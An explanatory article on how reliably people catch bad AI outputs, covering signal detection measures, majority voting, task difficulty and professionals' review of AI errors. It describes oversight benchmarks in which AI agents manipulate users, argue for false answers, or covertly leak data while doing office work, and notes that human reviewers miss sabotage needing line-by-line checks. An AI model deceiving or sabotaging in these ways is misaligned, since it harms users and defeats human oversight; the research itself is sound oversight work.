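# How reliably people detect bad AI work, and how this depends on the task and the AI's strategy

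## What does it mean for a human check of AI work to be reliable?

People check much of what AI systems produce, such as answers, computer code, mathematical proofs, draft medical notes, and research reports. The checker accepts or rejects each output, and others rely on that verdict. The check is reliable to the extent that the checker rejects bad work and accepts good work. Nobody does this every time, so researchers measure how often checkers accept bad work and how often they reject good work.

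Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on whether the overseer reliably detects errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to automated decision-making does not by itself produce better outcomes.

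### Where human verdicts enter an AI system's life

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that making AI systems behave as people want involves human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to supervising the finished system in use. They add that researchers have done surprisingly little work on how good those judgements are.

Some verdicts are used as training feedback, and the best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of several outputs they prefer. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A mistaken verdict used in training can do more damage than accepting one bad answer, because training rewards the model for whatever the raters wrongly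 liked. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that preference data and reward models are proxies that may fail to capture what people intend.

Other verdicts come during evaluation, when people grade a model's answers or audit its behaviour before release. Still others come once the AI is in use, when a doctor signs an AI-drafted note, a programmer merges AI-written code, or a security analyst decides whether an automated alarm is real. The same person can judge well in one of these roles and poorly in another, because the outputs, the time available and the consequences of a mistake differ.

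Checking AI work reliably is harder when the AI knows more about the task than the person does. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the idea is to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably, for example by giving the judge an AI assistant or by having two AIs argue opposite sides.

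### The basic measures

A *validator*, also called a reviewer, rater, overseer or judge, is a person who decides whether an AI output is acceptable. A *bad output* is one that is wrong or harmful according to the *ground truth*, a standard independent of the validator's opinion. The standard is obvious for a sum or a crashing program, but Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count errors against it. UK AISI assumes for its research problems that an output's quality is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately, but obtaining the ground truth in practice is a separate problem.

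Four rates describe what happens when a validator works through a pile of outputs:

- The *catch rate* is the share of bad outputs that the validator rejects.
- The *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs that the validator accepts, so it equals 1 minus the catch rate. Some papers call it the false positive rate, because they treat acceptance as the "positive" verdict.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that the validator rejects.
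- The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are bad before anyone checks them.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are bad, a base rate of 5%. The validator rejects 70% of the bad outputs and 10% of the good ones.

| | Validator rejects | Validator accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Good outputs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

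The validator catches 35 bad outputs, lets 15 through, and rejects 95 good ones. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (35 + 855) / 1,000, or 89%. Someone who accepts everything without reading it is right about all 950 good outputs and wrong about all 50 bad ones. That person's accuracy is 95%, higher than the validator's, even though their catch rate is zero.

Of the 870 outputs that the first validator accepts, 15 (1.7%) are bad. Without any check, 5% would be bad, so the check reduces the chance that an accepted output is bad by about two-thirds. But the validator also rejects 95 good outputs, which someone must now redo or look at again. These make up 73% of everything it rejects.

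These last figures depend heavily on the base rate. If the same validator, with the same catch and false alarm rates, checks 1,000 outputs of which half are bad, accuracy falls to 80% and a quarter of the accepted outputs are bad. If only 50 of 10,000 outputs are bad, the validator rejects 995 good outputs and catches 35 bad ones. UK AISI expects people who audit AI systems for rare sabotage to face roughly this last situation, in which nearly all outputs are good.

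Researchers studying human checks often choose material on which the AI fails a lot. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used test sets on which the screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect AI would have left the human raters little to correct. This is a sensible way to study corrections, but an accuracy figure from such a set does not apply to a workplace where 2% of outputs are bad.

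Shi and colleagues' results also show that overall accuracy can hide how well people detect unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that resemble AI oversight, some with AI help and some without, and took the most common answer from each group of three. The groups were right on 62.5% of items without help, and on 61.7% and 64.5% with two different kinds of help. But on detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent, their accuracy was 89.7% without help and only 81.2% and 84.9% with it, while their accuracy on safe plans was higher with help. Shi and colleagues treat these as comparisons between conditions, not as proof that the help made people worse at detecting unsafe plans.

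### Ability and readiness to reject

A validator might reject 90% of bad outputs because they are good at spotting faults, or because they reject almost everything. Signal detection theory is the standard way to distinguish between these explanations.

The theory treats each output as giving the validator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Bad outputs give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some good outputs look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. The validator rejects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average bad output and the average good one, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is where the validator puts the threshold. If H is the catch rate and F the false alarm rate, the usual formulas, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also use,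 are:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.7) is about 0.52 and Z(0.1) is about −1.28. The simple version of the theory assumes that the evidence from good outputs and the evidence from bad outputs each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have equal width.

For the validator in the example, d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.81 when calculated from the unrounded values, and c is about 0.38. Suppose a manager tells this validator to be stricter. The validator's ability to tell good outputs from bad has not changed, so d′ stays at 1.81, but the threshold drops until c is −0.38. The catch rate rises to 90% and the false alarm rate to 30%. In the pile of 1,000, the validator catches 45 bad outputs instead of 35 and lets 5 through instead of 15, but rejects 285 good outputs instead of 95. Accuracy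 therefore falls from 89% to 71%.

Whether the stricter validator is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The change prevents 10 misses and adds 190 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is plausible for a drug dose but not for a marketing slogan. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general rule: the best threshold depends on the base rate, the sensitivity, and the relative benefits and harms of the possible outcomes. A more sensitive validator could catch 90% of the bad work while keeping false alarms at 10%, but this takes a d′ of about 2.56, which a validator can't reach just by being told to be stricter.

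A catch rate without a false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of ability. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this argument about vigilance, the study of people who watch for rare events over long periods. Researchers have known for decades that these people catch less as time passes, and have usually blamed fading attention. False alarms should rise as catches fall if sensitivity has dropped, but should fall along with catches if people have only come to demand more evidence before they respond. When false alarms are close to zero from the start, they have no room to fall, so the two explanations can't be separated. The same problem affects any study of AI checking in which reviewers hardly ever reject good work.

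Benk and Miller show that a tool's design can move the threshold without changing overall performance. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked without AI. Others saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A further group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But the three groups that saw a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than the people without AI, with a threshold, c, that was lower by between 0.19 and 0.34. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, which is a rather strong conclusion to draw from lay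 volunteers doing word puzzles. Their narrower finding, that groups with equal accuracy can make a different mix of errors, does not depend on it.

The sign of c can mean opposite things in different papers, because it depends on what the researcher counts as a "hit". In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with language models as overseers, a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from an AI, a negative c means a tendency to accept.

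### Random and systematic error

If one reviewer catches 35 of 50 bad outputs, that 70% catch rate doesn't show whether the reviewer's errors are random or systematic. They are random if every bad output had a 70% chance of being caught, in which case a second reviewer would miss a different set of about 15. They are systematic if 35 of the outputs contain faults that every reviewer sees and 15 contain faults that no reviewer sees.

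This difference matters when more than one person checks. Suppose three validators each catch 70% of bad outputs and raise false alarms on 10% of good ones, and the group rejects an output when a majority of them reject it. If their errors are random and independent, the group catches 78% of the bad outputs and its false alarm rate drops to about 3%. With five validators, the catch rate is 84%. If the errors are systematic in the way just described, the group catches 35 of the 50 bad outputs regardless of how many validators it has.

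A majority vote can also do worse than a single validator. Suppose each validator has only a 20% chance of catching a certain kind of fault. A majority of three then catches it about 10% of the time, and a majority of five about 6%. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If voters err independently, the majority of a larger group is more often correct when each voter is more likely right than wrong, and more often wrong when each is more likely wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, limit the optimistic conclusion to "suitable circumstances". Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, is more sceptical, arguing that no single notion of probability justifies both the premise that voters are competent and the premise that they are independent.

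Reviewers of AI work can make the same mistakes for many reasons. UK AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human ratings. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can undermine scalable oversight in the same way. Collecting more ratings for training does not help much, because random mistakes largely cancel out but a mistake that most raters share remains in the data and the model learns from it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) rest much of their case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* on this problem. They argue that human approval does not show that a piece of research is correct where human judgement is systematically flawed.

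Random and systematic errors also need different remedies. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, treats the human judge as a noisy source of answers that a larger procedure can consult. Consulting the judge often enough corrects for random errors, but where the judge is systematically wrong, the procedure has to use different questions that the judge gets right. This is much harder, because in general nobody knows in advance which questions those are.

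### Answering a question and judging an answer

How well people do a task themselves is a poor estimate of how well they will check an AI's work on it. Questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too, so people's overall accuracy overstates their accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong, where a correction would be useful. In data from Shi and colleagues, unaided groups of three answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and the AI model Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. If their mistakes had been independent, the groups would also have been right on about 62.5% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but they were right on only 36.7%.

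Seeing the AI's answer also changes the task. In Benk and Miller's example, a forensic analyst searching digital files for a suspect has to decide whether something is a match. Once an AI makes a recommendation, the analyst must also decide whether to trust it, and this question becomes mixed up with the first. *Beyond AI advice* compares this advisory arrangement with one in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The tie-break relies on people being able to answer the question, whereas people who receive advice need a different skill, telling good advice from bad, and must also accept advice about as readily as the AI's accuracy warrants.

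Judging an answer can be easier or harder than producing one. Someone who could never find the factors of a large number can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. But a programmer who would have written a short function correctly may overlook the one wrong line in someone else's version.

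## On which kinds of task do people judge well or badly?

Lay people are fairly good at noticing when a chatbot is manipulating someone, but bad at noticing when an AI agent has slipped sabotage into routine office work. They can usually look up a short fact, but they do much worse on long texts, logic puzzles and specialist science. Most of the evidence comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the similarly titled one by Shi and colleagues.

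### Nine kinds of question

Xu and colleagues gave 1,886 questions from nine existing test sets to 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. They recruited people with experience evaluating AI systems through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. The participants could search the web and spent about three minutes on each question. The human score below is the accuracy of the most common answer among three people, and the AI score is the accuracy of the most common answer among 20 attempts. Both scores exclude the 40% of questions that Xu and colleagues used for tuning.

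| Test set | What the person has to do | Right by guessing | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Read a chat with an AI tutor and say whether the tutor's behaviour is suspicious | 50% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer a short factual question | near 0% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Web of Lies | Read a chat in which an AI may be promoting a false answer, and say whether its behaviour is suspicious | 50% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
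| FACTS Search | Answer a factual question by searching, sometimes by linking several facts | near 0% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY | Answer a question about a long story | 25% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer a graduate-level science question | 25% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| SHADE-Arena | Read the log of an AI agent doing office work and say whether its behaviour is suspicious | 50% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
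| BIG-Bench | Solve a reasoning puzzle | varies | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer a very hard academic question | varies | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Overall, without SimpleQA | | | 49.9% | 68.9% |

In six of the nine sets, people answer questions themselves instead of judging AI work, so their scores measure what they know or can find out. This is only a rough guide to how well they would check somebody else's answer. In the other three sets, Hidden Agenda, Web of Lies and SHADE-Arena, which have 306 questions in total, people judge something an AI did. On the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, the groups of three were right just under 30% of the time, compared with 49.9% overall. Shi and colleagues' data show the same pattern.

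Lucky guesses also raise scores more on some tasks than on others. FACTS Search has no options to choose from, so the raw gap between its score of 69.4% and QuALITY's 61.1% understates the difference in performance. On GPQA, the correct answer was always the first option because of how the data set stores its answers, though Xu and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

The AI's lead of 19 percentage points is weak evidence about people and AI in general, because Xu and colleagues deliberately looked for questions on which AI does much better than lay people. Some of these public questions may also have been in GPT-5-mini's training data. Stronger models exist and would score higher. Specialists would presumably score higher than lay people, above all on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The two forms of AI assistance that Xu and colleagues tried barely raised the combined accuracy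 of people and AI.

### Manipulation and sabotage

Accuracy alone does not give a catch rate, but it does put limits on one if the base rate is known. Write b for the base rate, H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate. Then:

accuracy = b × H + (1 − b) × (1 − F)

In the three deception sets, the AI was deceptive in 64 of 100 Hidden Agenda transcripts, 67 of 100 from Web of Lies and 71 of 106 from SHADE-Arena. The following estimates assume that the transcripts used for scoring had the same mix. The groups of three caught at least 74% of the deceptive transcripts in Hidden Agenda and at least 60% in Web of Lies, even if they never raised a false alarm. In SHADE-Arena they caught at most 63%, and probably much less. They caught 38% if their false alarm rate was 50%, and 19% if it was 10%. Someone who always answered "suspicious" would have been right on 67% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts,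 while people were right on 42.2%.

The three sets differ in what a person has to notice. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tries to get its user to click a suspicious link, run obscure code or find someone's email address. In Web of Lies, an assistant argues for a wrong answer to a factual question. In SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out a legitimate job, such as booking travel or managing accounts, and also completes a harmful side task, such as leaking sensitive information.

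Xu and colleagues read the transcripts on which people and the AI disagreed and found that the two noticed different things. People recognised social manipulation, such as a chat that kept steering towards a researcher's email address, but missed technical threats such as bad links presented as learning material. In the SHADE-Arena logs, people spotted behaviour that resembles everyday fraud but missed sabotage that could only be found by comparing each action with the instructions, such as the agent allocating the wrong amounts. People seem to catch deception that resembles something they have met before, but miss it when they would have to check a dull record line by line. This interpretation rests on a small number of transcripts, but it fits the scores.

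The exact figures may not be reliable. A Hidden Agenda chat counted as deceptive only if the original user had done what the assistant wanted, so outside readers caught most of the manipulations that had worked on the user. But the readers had a large advantage, because they were asked "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" and so knew what to look for. Another AI model also wrote everything after the opening turns of the innocent chats, and readers may have responded to the difference in style. In SHADE-Arena, a log counted as innocent if the agent had not completed the sabotage, even if it had tried. A reader who flagged a failed attempt would have been marked wrong, so 42.2% may understate how well people did.

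The Web of Lies results also suggest that people tend to misjudge the same transcripts. Individuals were right 73.3% of the time, and so was the majority vote of three people. If their errors had been independent and every transcript equally hard, the majority would have been right about 82% of the time. This is weak evidence because there were only 60 transcripts, but it is what we would expect if some of the lies fool nearly everyone.

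### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Lay people do badly on GPQA because they don't know enough science. A chemist could settle many of the chemistry questions, but some work is difficult even for experts to judge. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute use two distinctions to describe such work.

A task is *crisp* if it has clear criteria of success, so that people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. A task is *fuzzy* if it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Crisp and fuzzy are the ends of a spectrum. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* if human judgement about whether an output is correct is systematically flawed, and *easy to supervise* if it is not.

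Crisp tasks include proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. Saying whether a picture contains a bus is a fuzzy task, but easy to supervise. Working out what a research paper implies is also fuzzy, and often hard to supervise.

People can judge a task reliably even when it is impossible to specify completely. The bus example is fuzzy in the sense that nobody can write down a complete rule for what counts as a bus. People still hardly ever disagree about buses, because they have seen thousands and recognise another at a glance. The concept is vague only in borderline cases, such as a minibus converted into a camper van, and most pictures are not close to borderline.

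In another, contrasting example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI has produced ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent evidence will be very confident. But if all ten assume the same wrong theory of how such systems behave, the reviewer's conclusion could be badly mistaken even though each paper follows soundly from that theory. Nobody can tell at a glance whether evidence has been weighed correctly, and few people have ever found out whether they weighed it correctly in the past.

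Agreement among experts does not guarantee that they are right either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, without supporting evidence. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

A crisp task can still be hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues apply the easy-hard distinction only to fuzzy tasks, and they define a crisp task as one where people can verify success. In practice, whether people can verify it depends a lot on who is checking and how long they have. A proof has a clear criterion of success, but a reader can miss the step that fails, and Bowkis and colleagues mention AI-written proofs that are compelling but false. Many of the BIG-Bench puzzles, such as deeply nested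 true-or-false expressions, have one definite answer that anyone could reach with enough patience, but people got only 29.7% of the set right. It seems better to treat difficulty as depending on the task, the reviewer and the time available. Bowkis and colleagues come close to this when they suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, because the experts' verdicts can then serve as the ground truth.

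Tasks that look crisp can also contain fuzzy parts. When an AI agent tests another model for bad behaviour, it may report a simple count of failures. But that count depends on decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did, and a reviewer who checks only the count has not checked those decisions.

### What makes an output easier to check

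If difficulty depends on more than the subject, people should catch a larger share of bad AI work when the output is short, when they can easily test whether it is right, when they have access to sources, and when they soon learn whether their past verdicts were right. The evidence supports these to different degrees, and it is strongest for access to sources.

#### Length

Bowkis and colleagues list writing among the fuzzy tasks that people supervise easily. This is plausible for judging style, but much less so for judging whether a text is faithful to its source. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined AI-written summaries that human annotators had labelled faithful to the original document. In four collections, five language models all flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful in 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of these summaries. An annotator then compared the flagged sentences with the source for up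 to 25 of the flagged summaries per collection. Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful, with errors including invented content, swapped names and overstatements.

In the worst collection, this would mean that very roughly three in ten of the summaries people passed contained at least one false sentence. The estimate depends on a small sample and one annotator, and it counts only errors that all five models noticed. It is not a miss rate, because it does not count the bad summaries that people rejected. But it suggests that people who give a single verdict on a whole text can pass a bad sentence along with good ones, and that they should check long outputs in smaller pieces.

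Long material also makes it harder to pay attention. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had pre-screened crowd workers evaluate AI summaries and offered them a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% passed, although the check was designed to be simple and visible. The study concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements. That may be too broad, since Xu and colleagues also gave people long stories to read and excluded only 4 of 424 participants for failing attention checks. However, their checks were simple questions unrelated to the task, and they recruited from a more experienced pool.

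*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people evaluating chatbot answers relied more on surface features, such as fluency, as the tasks became denser. The study used different tasks and a different scoring method in each of its three rounds, so it can't show that density was the cause.

People can judge badly even when the task is short. A question from Humanity's Last Exam can be a few lines long, but people got only 12.5% of them right. QuALITY is a better test of how length affects judgment, because the answer is always somewhere in the story. People tended to miss QuALITY questions that required an exact detail from a long passage, and did better on those they could answer from a general understanding of the plot.

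#### A cheap test

SimpleQA questions are easy to check because a person can search for a page that gives the answer. People got 81.7% of them right, but only 69.4% on FACTS Search, where some questions require several facts in sequence. All 12 FACTS Search questions that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong needed only one fact, such as the oldest film that a certain actress produced. The questions that GPT-5-mini got right and people got wrong required a chain of facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. Each fact is easy to look up, but people have to work out which facts they need and get all of them right.

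GPQA's questions were designed so that a web search would not settle the answer, and people's accuracy dropped to 44.3%. People can test answers to the BIG-Bench puzzles, but doing so is tedious. Accuracy seems to depend on whether a person can carry out the test in the few minutes available, and a clear criterion of success does not ensure this. SHADE-Arena fits the same explanation. A reader could in principle compare every action in the log with the agent's instructions, but few people will do so when they are paid for only three minutes.

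These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the test sets differ in much more than the effort needed to check an answer. GPQA requires knowledge that most people lack, and even a normally easy test would take a lot of effort for someone who couldn't understand its result.

#### Access to sources

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested experimentally how access to sources affects people's judgement of AI answers. In the study, 560 people in the United States rated the accuracy of AI answers to everyday questions from 1 to 5. The researchers had prepared a true answer, a slightly false one and a badly false one for each question. Some participants saw only the question and answer, others also saw screenshots of the top three Google results, and a third group ran a search themselves.

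People who saw screenshots of search results and people who searched for themselves both rated false answers as less accurate than people without search results did. The screenshots made no significant difference to ratings of true answers, and people who searched for themselves rated true answers higher. If search results had only made people more suspicious, ratings of true answers should have fallen too. Search results therefore seem to have helped people tell true answers from false ones, which in signal detection theory is a gain in sensitivity and not just a stricter threshold.

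The participants also rated badly false answers as less accurate than slightly false ones, which suggests that small errors are harder to catch, with or without sources. The study doesn't show how many false answers people would have accepted, because a rating of 3 is neither an acceptance nor a rejection. The search group also had to upload a screenshot of their results, whereas someone checking an AI's answer at work can skip the search.

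Access to sources does not make people reliable either. In one of the most realistic tests of lay people checking AI claims, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) took 1,918 sentences from the responses of Google's Gemini models to users, and asked 475 people to research each one online and judge whether it was accurate. They compared these judgments with labels from carefully selected raters. Individuals matched the labels 75.1% of the time and majorities 80.6%, while an AI system with a search engine reached 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, majorities did better than the AI, matching 71.3% of the labels against its 60.5%.

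Nearly everything about this task made errors easier to catch. The outputs were single sentences, the facts were often available online, and the participants knew to look for errors. Even so, one in four individual verdicts was wrong. If most of Gemini's sentences were true, people could have caught far fewer than 75% of the false ones.

#### Feedback and practice

Quick feedback is the feature with the least direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues use the history of science to argue that it matters. Physicists have made plenty of bad judgements, but they can often test a hypothesis, so later work tends to expose the mistakes. In psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify with confidence, mistakes are corrected less reliably. This argument is about whole fields over decades, so it doesn't show that a reviewer who learns whether each verdict was right will catch more errors the next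 day.

Xu and colleagues' comparison cannot show how feedback affects people's judgement, because none of its test sets varied feedback. The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who later repeated their fact-checking task with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, a gain of 7.6 percentage points, compared with the 5.5 points that majority voting had added in the first round. But practice is not the same as feedback, and the two rounds did not include exactly the same people. If the weaker raters were less likely to return, part of the gain would reflect who took part rather than what they had learned.

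Bowkis and colleagues worry most about judgements where feedback would come too late. Reviewers who wrongly pass a factual claim can often discover the mistake and do better next time, but if they wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe to release, they may find out only after it has caused serious harm.

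## How often do doctors, teachers and lawyers catch AI errors?

Professionals miss many AI errors even in their own field. In one experiment on mammograms, very experienced radiologists gave the right answer less than half the time when shown a wrong answer that supposedly came from an AI. In a study of hospital notes, five of six emergency physicians deleted a made-up treatment that an AI had added. Experience helps with some errors, but few studies properly measure the share of errors that professionals catch, and nobody knows that share for lawyers.

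### Teachers and wrong marks

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would correct an obviously wrong mark. Each teacher saw one student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a human colleague or from an AI grading system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so a teacher could find the fair mark by counting.

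The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off. When the original mark was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the source of their headline figure of a 22% larger gap.

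When the mark was too lenient, teachers were 1.81 points off with the AI label and 1.93 with the colleague label, which is not a significant difference. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 0.30-point effect here too, but a combined analysis found that the AI label reduced accuracy more when the mark was too harsh.

Most of the error that teachers left uncorrected had little to do with AI. They removed slightly more than half of the 3-point error when a harsh mark came from a colleague, and slightly less than half when it came from an AI. When the mark was lenient, they removed about 40% or less. They may have left some of that leniency in place deliberately, since several commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade. Physicians also seem to follow bad advice from people about as readily as bad advice from machines. *Augmentation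 or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

The teachers' averages don't give a catch rate, because a larger gap could mean either that more teachers left the 5 untouched or that teachers changed it by less. The experiment also included no correct marks, so it can't show how often teachers would wrongly change one. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), a follow-up registered by the same researchers, is designed to test whether explanations and context help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

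### Doctors and AI-drafted notes

Some doctors now have to check AI-drafted notes and replies to patients before signing or sending them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts of the notes that emergency physicians write when a patient leaves. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each wrote a final note with that draft in front of them, and all but the least experienced removed the false entry. That is a catch rate of 83%, but with only six physicians and one error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

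Six other drafts left something out. When the six physicians wrote notes for the same cases without AI, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing details were not critical to safety, and they may be right. But physicians who don't think to write something down probably won't notice when an AI leaves it out either.

Reviews of AI drafting tools suggest that omissions are especially hard to catch. *For the record*, a 2026 review of tools that turn consultations into notes, explains that the reader has to notice what is missing instead of correcting what is there. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) says that to find an omission in a reply to a patient, a busy clinician has to look beyond the patient's question and work through a separate checklist. For example, a reply about a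 rash can be correct in every sentence and still fail to ask whether the patient has started a new medicine.

People are much better at catching some errors that are visible on the page. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably a favourable case, because a misheard word often looks out of place and a clinician who was in the room may remember what was said. A plausible symptom invented in a fluent summary is harder to notice.

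Records from ordinary clinical use usually leave out the errors that doctors miss. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes and reported invented content in 11.5% of them and omissions in 18%. They had no concerns about 68% of the notes, but some of those notes could contain errors they overlooked.

The number of AI drafts that clinicians leave unused is also a poor measure of how often they catch errors. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the replies that an AI drafted for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so they may have left many drafts unused without finding fault with them.

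### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Researchers can avoid the problem of unseen errors by planting errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of this kind with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

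Other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group an answer came from. The group with sound recommendations scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group with some flawed ones. Its leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

These averages understate the damage, because they include the three cases on which everyone had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, and the cases were about equally hard, the physicians with flawed advice made the right leading diagnosis in roughly 62% of the cases with planted errors. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites better evidence that bad advice does harm. In a simulated study of 223 health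 professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below the baseline.

Doctors can also give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they underweighted the predictions. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 50 physicians with a similar result. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those who could not and 92% for GPT-4 alone. A doctor who discounts everything the AI suggests will reject more of its errors but also more of its good advice, without getting better at telling them apart.

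If an AI is seldom wrong and often helpful, doctors can miss most of its errors and still find more disease with it than without it. A good screening system would be wrong far less often than the AI in experiments with planted errors. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or to screening with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 under standard screening.

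### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have repeatedly filed court documents that cite cases an AI made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known early example that a New York federal court decided in June 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT and submitted fabricated case law. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists that decision and many later ones. For a Maryland case from January 2026, it lists one invented legal authority, one invented exhibit or submission, and four misrepresented ones, all attributed to a lawyer.

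The list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions worldwide, roughly 90% of them from 2025. But many entries do not involve a lawyer. The software vendor Vaquill counted 1,492 entries from the United States in October 2026, of which only 587 did. The rest involve people such as litigants who represent themselves, so they are not evidence about professional review. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

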